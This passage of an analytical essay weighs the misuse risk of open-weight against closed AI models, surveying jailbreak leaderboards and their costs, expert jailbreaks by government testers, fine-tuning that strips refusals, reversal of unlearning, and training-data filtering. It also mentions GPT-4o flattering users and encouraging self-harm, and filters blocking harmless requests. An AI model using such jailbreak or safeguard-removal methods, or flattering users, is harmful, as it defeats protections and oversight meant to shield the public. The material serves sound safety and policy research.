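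The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version too. But in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that the developer can't guarantee anyone will adopt the update, and that products built on the old version inherit its flaws.

Repair has limits in a closed service as well. A developer can't fix a jailbreak that it hasn't discovered, and an attacker who finds an effective one has good reason to keep it secret. A patch also can't take back answers that the model has already given. The benefit of being able to repair a closed model therefore depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes the problem.

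### Withdrawing the model

The objection concludes from these premises that robustness requirements burden developers for being open, not for creating risk. Irreversibility is the most direct answer. If a developer can't take back a release, asking it for more evidence beforehand is a response to risk, even though this burdens open developers more. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and propose letting developers release more capable models openly only as they demonstrate safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

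Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The fault in GPT-4o had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but a developer can also use the ability to withdraw a model against misuse, and that ability made the temporary block on Anthropic's Fable 5 possible.

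Suppose pre-release tests miss a weakness that leads to ten serious frauds a month. A closed developer that notices after two months and withdraws the model limits the total to 20. If the model is open and criminals use it for two years, until something better replaces it, the total is 240. The closed model's advantage shrinks if its developer takes a year to notice.

The contrast isn't absolute. Bengio and colleagues say that websites hosting an open model can take it down, which deters many casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find a copy. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, and nobody could recall those either. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

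The *International AI Safety Report* and Casper and colleagues both conclude that these differences remain even though both kinds of model can fail. The two works are not fully independent, since Bengio is an author of both and Casper belonged to the report's writing group. But neither is advocacy for a closed-model company. One of Casper's co-authors works at Hugging Face, and both works describe substantial benefits of open weights, including for safety research.

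### What Amodei asked for

The best-known version of the reply is Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 during the row over a possible ban on Chinese models. Amodei wrote that open-weight models, wherever they come from, potentially carry more risk of misuse than closed ones because "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage". He added that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". That passage doesn't mention repair, but Axios had reported five days earlier that he made that argument too.

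He firmly rejected a ban. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would therefore do nothing about misuse and would only protect American AI companies from competition. He worried more that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has, a risk that exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He wanted to address that risk by restricting chip sales to China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation.

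To deal with misuse, he asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. He thought testing would work only if it were global, which would require China's agreement. He said that whether open models are riskier, and whether anyone can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentioned joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as one possible way to make open models safer.

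This position is more open to evidence than critics suggest when they accuse its supporters of wanting a ban. A test before release can show what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but not how many misusers a company's monitoring will catch later, which is a large part of the alleged difference between the two kinds of release.

Someone who opposes a ban on all open-weight models can still support blocking individual ones. In June, Amodei argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, called the July statement ambiguous, because it supports open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In August,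 Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

### From a difference to a rule

Safeguards on open and closed models both fail, but not necessarily equally. This reply is incomplete, though, because open and closed releases could differ in all four ways and the difference could still be too small to justify a rule.

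The four claims are reasons to think that a closed release prevents a larger share of harm than an open one, but they don't establish how much harm there is to prevent. Let U be the expected marginal harm from releasing a model with no safeguards, c the share of that harm that a closed release would prevent, and o the share that an open release would prevent. Keeping the model closed then prevents U × (c − o) more harm than releasing it openly. If U is 100 serious crimes a year, c is 60 per cent and o is 10 per cent, closed release prevents 50 more crimes a year than open release. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already in circulation, U is close to zero and so is the benefit of keeping the model closed, however good the company's monitoring is.

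OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 can support either side. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. With capabilities so similar, any large difference in danger had to come from the controls. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, which suggests that releasing one more added little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each seems acceptable.

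A regulator must also weigh the rule's benefit against its drawbacks. The July letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines take years to develop and distribute. The balance could easily differ between biology and hacking, so a single rule for both might be wrong for one of them.

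Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) agrees that nobody can revoke a download or limit its use on someone else's hardware. But it argues that restricting weights does little against attackers who can train or steal a model, and that closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because extra time is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, and restrictions do hinder less skilled attackers, the group whose misuse Clymer and colleagues try to measure.

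Alexander also accepts that open weights remove gatekeeping, but opposes spending political effort on a pre-emptive ban. He expects the first serious crimes committed with open models to be limited, and the government to react strongly afterwards. A ban at that point could stop new releases but not remove the copies people already have, so waiting works only if those copies can't do much worse than the crime that prompted the ban. Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve too fast for a mild warning to come first, but thinks this is less likely.

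### Where the sides really part

Few people on either side deny that closed safeguards sometimes fail or that downloads are permanent. Their disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How much does it cost to break a closed model's safeguards? If a novice can do it cheaply for a whole domain, the objection is strong. If it takes experts weeks, a list of successful jailbreaks exaggerates how exposed the model is.
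- What protection survives in a downloaded model when someone tries to remove it? Missing knowledge might be harder to restore than refusals are to remove. The more that survives, the less an open developer loses by giving up control.
- How many serious misusers does monitoring actually stop? It could catch careless people while missing those who spread their questions across accounts or make them look innocent.
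- How much does patching achieve? It matters whether developers find jailbreaks before attackers have used them, and whether each repair closes off a whole method or only one wording.
- How much is partial protection worth? Stopping nine fraudsters in ten prevents a lot of fraud. For a weapon that could kill millions, it matters more whether the person who gets through is the one able to build it, and people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much of that risk to accept.

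## How hard it is to break a closed model's safeguards

The cost of breaking a closed model's safeguards varies widely between companies and between subjects. In July 2026 an automated search found universal jailbreaks for two leading closed models for under $300 each, but found none for two others. Even so, government experts had broken the safeguards of every model they had tried by the end of 2025, and they have broken those of at least two major models since. The objection's first premise is that attackers regularly defeat closed safeguards, and whether that is true depends on the model and the attackers.

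### FAR.AI's comparison of four closed models

The most direct comparison is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' APIs.

The team started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways, so they drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester also put together 500 by hand, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice.

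The team then wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without giving a purpose. The other half were less technical but openly malicious.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it in any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests by the same standard, then ran those that passed on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75 per cent).

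An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, addressed the actual request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. An answer that sounded willing but gave only safety advice did not count. The team checked the graders against human judgements of 600 answers and found that they missed about 24 per cent of the successes and counted about 2 per cent of the failures as successes. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

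| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the hand-built combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. The hand-built combinations were also more likely to work in several domains. They did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that experience mostly helped the expert exploit the same gaps more efficiently.

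Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned to the market, when Anthropic had already dealt with the jailbreak behind the government's June restrictions, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. But they also found no universal jailbreaks in the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the good result wasn't limited to one version. The security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own index that summer, as it reported in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026).

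### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the team's API spending on the random search, roughly $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The figure excludes the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time, and the cost of replacing any banned accounts. Timm and colleagues consider the figures useful for comparing models, but not for estimating what someone without their tools would pay.

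An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. So the team also estimated the cost of finding a first one, discounting near-duplicates and including the cost of checking that it works reliably. Outside biology, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Which domain looks weakest also depends on how the cost of a jailbreak is estimated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, the lowest of any domain. But by the estimate for a first jailbreak, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards failed.

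The figure of over $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical bound. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 combinations of that kind would work. An attacker drawing at random would then need to try more than 300 on average, which the team priced at $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, and if no combination in the pool works, the search would fail however much the attacker spent. A different kind of attack could also cost much less.

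FAR.AI's main finding is that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold. That figure applies to an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests and quickly drops the ones that fail. If the attacker fully tests every combination instead, the estimated cost of a hacking jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $581 to $6,200, nearly half the bound for Fable 5. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried, so the ranking is much better established than the size of the gap.

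The team also didn't check whether the models' answers were correct, and a jailbroken model might give detailed instructions that don't work. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92 per cent, but newer work at Anthropic found almost no loss in recent models, according to notes on an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Gleave concluded that nobody should rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

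### Why biology was different

Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, even the weaker ones. Expert-guided attacks found none for Grok 4.5 either, although they had found ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. The announcement therefore overstates the result when it describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, so xAI had strengthened its safeguards only in biology.

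Filters outside the model are a likely reason. When Timm and colleagues sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked at least four in five before the model began to answer. Google's and xAI's services blocked none of the hacking requests at that stage, while Anthropic's blocked every request in every domain. Blocking at this stage doesn't explain every result, since OpenAI's service blocked hardly any of the chemical requests this way and GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood all the chemical attacks, presumably because of its refusal training or checks on its answers.

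Gleave offers two explanations for the attention to biology. One is that developers' voluntary commitments concentrated on it first, and safeguards take about a year of testing to mature. The other is that dangerous questions are easier to identify in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already list the chemical weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

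Strict filters can also hinder users with harmless requests. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, and the service treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. In *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI writes that the new hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless work. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't count this against a model, so a company could score perfectly by refusing to discuss chemistry at all. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rival index on 1 December that also scores models on whether they answer harmless requests.

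### What experts can do that the search could not

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes each attempt based on the model's response to the last one. One example is the automated attack published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Such attacks cost much more to run, but Timm and colleagues note that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A score of zero on the leaderboard means a model withstood cheap, fixed attacks, and AISI's own work shows that skilled people can get further than those attacks do.

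In spring 2026, AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak that made the model give prohibited help with every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. FAR.AI later searched the same model and found nothing, although OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between.

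OpenAI reports that AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in several rounds before the launch on 9 July and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI began testing the model the week after the launch, so it was attacking a service that OpenAI had just repaired with AISI's help.

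AISI had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its rules, and told them immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. A criminal would have to guess why an attempt failed. The hours AISI spent are therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need, though its results are good evidence that the weaknesses exist.

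In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, named GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest advanced model in which someone had found a universal jailbreak, again for hacking. They may mean one that AISI found. The model's clean result on the leaderboard doesn't show that nobody can break it. Gleave, whose organisation produced that result, doesn't claim that the model is unbreakable, and estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

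Anthropic's classifiers have a similar record. Testers attacked a prototype for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but a participant in a public challenge in February 2025 found one.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 chips running non-stop for a year. It then tested the best jailbreak it found on a hacking benchmark. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0 per cent, and after further repairs it completed none.

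These figures show why it can be misleading to say only that someone has "jailbroken" a closed model. This jailbreak worked almost perfectly on the model but mostly failed on the service. Each task in the test also took hundreds of steps, so the safeguards had many chances to catch the jailbreak.

Much of the improvement in GPT-5.6 seems to have come from the layers around the model, which would not have been included if OpenAI had published the weights. OpenAI found that Sol's own resistance to jailbreaks was similar to its predecessors'. Without the outer layers, Sol responded safely to 94.3 per cent of OpenAI's test requests about severe biological dangers, slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 95.8 per cent.

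The outer layers also work better in some areas than others. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of dangerous biology conversations but 80.6 per cent of dangerous hacking ones. This is consistent with AISI's repeated success in getting past safeguards against hacking.

### Expert time and the comparison with open models

AISI has also measured safeguards by how long its own team takes to break them. Xander Davies of AISI presented several of these times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The team broke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this difference as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

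This compares only two models, so it doesn't mean that all closed models became 40 times harder to break. Davies also reported that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Within a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The team had eventually broken every model it tried.

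Davies attributes the progress more to companies' spending on classifiers and extra training than to models becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A company that doesn't invest in safeguards can't expect them to improve just because its models do. Differences in investment may explain why models of similar ability did so differently in FAR.AI's tests.

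According to the written summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This is the figure people are most likely to quote in a debate about open weights, but Davies didn't give it in the talk, and the summary doesn't explain which models or requests it compares. It could mean that the closed model took five hours and the open one took 20 minutes, or that the closed model took ten minutes and the open one took 40 seconds, in which case neither had safeguards worth much. In the talk, Davies said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can change the weights directly.

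Even if the ratio is right, it is smaller than some of the differences among closed models. Within one model, the safeguards took five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for other subjects, a factor of 30. Knowing only that a model is closed is therefore not much help in estimating how long its safeguards would take to break.

The first version of FAR.AI's leaderboard can't show how open and closed models compare, because it included only closed ones. FAR.AI left out open-weight models while it worked out a fair standard for them. It does test each leading open-weight release, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In November its researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) published one such test, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests when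 asked directly and with up to 99.4 per cent under attack.

Gleave estimates that breaking safeguards takes weeks for the best closed models and hours for open ones. That gap is wide and in the same direction as AISI's ratio, but the estimates are rough, and Grok 4.5's safeguards would probably be about as quick to break as an open model's.

### Results since September 2026

Companies have replaced most of the models in these tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for two newer ones, both from November. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon.

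A low success rate per attempt can overstate how well a model is protected, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and one useful answer gives an attacker far less than a universal jailbreak would. Fifty attempts to get help with chemical weapons might also attract attention. Still, the results suggest that neither model is immune to attack in this domain, and that Google's newest model has not caught up with OpenAI's.

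Persistence also made a large difference in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 slightly older closed models. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 8 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2 per cent of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of the longer ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 3 and 25 per cent. For one version of Grok, switching on the setting that makes the model reason before answering coincided with a drop of 45 percentage points in the attack success rate. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding problems, but FAR.AI found a similar spread between models.

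### Fine-tuning through an API

Closed models are most like open ones when their developers sell fine-tuning, which gives each customer a private copy of the model to use through the API. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere used such services to remove the safeguards of several closed models. FAR.AI describes some of its work on fine-tuning in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

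A customer who fine-tunes a closed model never receives the weights. But if the customer's private copy no longer refuses, it will keep complying without a new trick for each question, as a downloaded model does once someone has removed its refusals. A developer that advertises a robust public model while selling fine-tuning with few checks is therefore open to the charge of hypocrisy that defenders of open weights make.

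A fine-tuned closed model differs from an open-weight model if the company still runs its classifiers on the fine-tuned copy. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how much that could help. The jailbreak got past most of the model's own refusals, as fine-tuning might, but the outer safeguards still cut its success rate from 83 to 10 per cent. If a company runs fine-tuned copies without those safeguards, a customer who removes the model's refusals through fine-tuning has removed nearly all of its protection.

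Besides inspecting the training examples, a company can test the fine-tuned copy before handing it over, or sell fine-tuning only to organisations it has verified. The simplest option is to offer fine-tuning only for models that have little knowledge of weapons or hacking. How far fine-tuning undermines closed release therefore depends on whether a company offers it for its most capable models and which classifiers cover the copies. The leaderboard and AISI's times don't measure this. FAR.AI sent all its attacks as ordinary chat messages, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how a fine-tuned copy would behave, if customers could buy one.

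Regulators could close this gap without treating anyone unfairly. The EU Code's wording on fine-tuning attacks is not limited to open-weight models. A closed-model developer that sells fine-tuning should have to show how well its safeguards hold up in the fine-tuned copies its customers use.

### How much of the first premise survives

The evidence supports the premise if it means that sufficiently skilled people can break closed models. Experts have broken even the best-defended ones, and AISI expects to do so again. But the objection holds only if closed safeguards also protect the public little better than an open model's refusals do.

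The objection's premise was close to true for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, at least outside biology. Anyone with a toolkit like FAR.AI's could have found a reusable jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, and an experienced person could have found hundreds of them. The objection would have been fair against a rule that gave these models credit merely for being closed. The premise is misleading for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the cheap attacks failed and the successful ones required expertise and often privileged access, both of which most people who might misuse a model lack.

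Defenders of open weights can still point to closed models with weaker safeguards. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok instead. As long as a capable closed model is this easy to break, keeping a similarly capable open model off the market prevents less harm than a comparison with Fable 5 would suggest.

This argument holds only while those safeguards remain weak. Timm and colleagues write that the defences Grok and Gemini lacked are publicly known and already used by other companies, so xAI and Google could adopt them without a scientific breakthrough. Gleave expects that if all American developers matched the best safeguards on closed models, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

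## What protection survives in a downloaded model

A downloaded model can keep some protection if its developer left dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A model trained without dangerous biology can still lack that knowledge after a lot of hostile retraining, at least at small scale, though hacking is much harder to leave out. Critics of open release often say that a downloaded model has no protection at all. This is true of classifiers, which users can leave switched off, and nearly true of refusal training, which researchers have undone with a few dozen examples.

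### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. For example, a publisher's chatbot that refuses to name the murderer in a novel still retains that information. Further training can therefore undo the refusals with far less work than it would take to teach a model biology or programming.

Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research that broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous knowledge. They conclude that unlearning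 had obscured the knowledge without removing it.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, so a business that adapts a model for customer service may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

Classifiers can be worth publishing even though users can choose not to run them. In July 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported. Tse and colleagues write that such tools prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give businesses a starting point for their own protections.

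Size is a further obstacle. Fine-tuning or even running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from the most capable open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has already altered, and then need only the hardware to run it.

### What the refusals were hiding

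Researchers at FAR.AI wrote software that measures how much more dangerous an open model becomes without its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking by the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests it complies with. The multiple-choice questions are mostly harmless themselves but indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between the released model's score and its score after its safeguards are removed.

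Suppose a small model answers 35 per cent of the questions correctly and a large one 75 per cent. Both comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests before their refusals are removed and 90 per cent afterwards. The small model's score rises from 3.5 to 31.5 per cent, a gap of 28 points, and the large model's rises from 7.5 to 67.5 per cent, a gap of 60 points. The refusals were equally strong and equally easy to remove in both models, but the large model's had blocked many more correct answers.

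Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Meta's Llama-3 family (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family (0.5 billion to 72 billion), and the gap widened as the models got larger. One of their methods for removing safeguards fine-tunes a model on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The other edits the weights directly, needs no training and harms the model's answers to ordinary questions less. A single server with eight AI chips can handle either method for models of up to about 300 billion parameters.

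The score is a rough measure. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would score about 25 per cent. The score also doesn't show whether the model's answers to the harmful requests would work. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted a test with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, but knew of none, and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. Both model families are now old, but the finding about size probably still applies, because larger models usually have more knowledge and their refusals are not correspondingly harder to remove.

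A developer could run these tests before release, which is roughly what the EU Code's duties to test and disclose require. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models' dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

### Tests of Z.ai's GLM models

Recent tests of leading open models suggest that some attackers wouldn't need to remove any safeguards. In summer 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in, on offensive hacking and on biology with both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete that part of the test.

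A US government test found that GLM-5.2 does have refusal training, although "refused none" suggests otherwise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them under the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

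CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) over up to 300 steps. None of the tasks had an openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The two results are compatible. GLM-5.2 refused mainly when a request stated a bad intention, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving the intention out. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails applies here, since a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. CAISI ran the American models with their classifiers on and did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

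The UK's AI Security Institute similarly reported in July 2026 that safeguards had barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. The company also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, thought no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release. But Z.ai can enforce verification only on its own service. Once the weights are public, the rule won't stop unverified users from using those functions in a downloaded copy, unless the published model lacks them.

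GLM-5.3 appears to have had safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the report's figures on what GLM-5.3 can do. The model built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none. An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several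 unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because GLM-5.3 is a free competitor to Claude. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that a lot of money is at stake in the dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, while Amodei urges caution. Anthropic also chose the attacks and could have prepared Claude for simple ones. The success rates against GLM-5.3 are easier to trust than the comparison with Claude, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. They are also plausible because CAISI found that the previous version never refused to build exploits. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

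Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is about 20 times the $58 that FAR.AI spent on each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, but less than a tenth of the $14,000 minimum it estimated for Fable 5. On price alone, GLM-5.3 was better protected than Grok 4.5, one of the main American closed models, which supports the double-standard objection. But xAI can patch a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, whereas removing GLM-5.3's safeguards produces a permanently altered copy that other people can share for free.

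Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran privately. The effects of image generators have been observed for longer, and Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

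### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. Someone would have to train it on the subject, which takes suitable data, computing power and enough expertise to tell whether the training worked.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on that kind of text. The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

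For comparison, if each of the 51 examples in FAR.AI's removal set were 1,000 tokens long, the whole set would come to 51,000 tokens, about one six-thousandth of 300 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one concerns willingness and the other knowledge, but they give a rough idea of how much more material an attacker needs to teach a model a subject than to undo its refusals. A novice is unlikely to have hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant biology, though a government laboratory might.

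Casper and colleagues also report that the filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. To limit the computing power used, the researchers accepted a crude filter that removed many harmless documents too.

Several expert reviews now favour curating and filtering training data. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls this "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences available. These endorsements are less independent than they seem, because Stephen Casper, the second author of *Deep Ignorance*, was also a lead writer of the *Singapore Consensus* and gave feedback on Tse and colleagues' framework. Other groups, including one at Anthropic, have separately found that filtering reduces what models know about dangerous biology.

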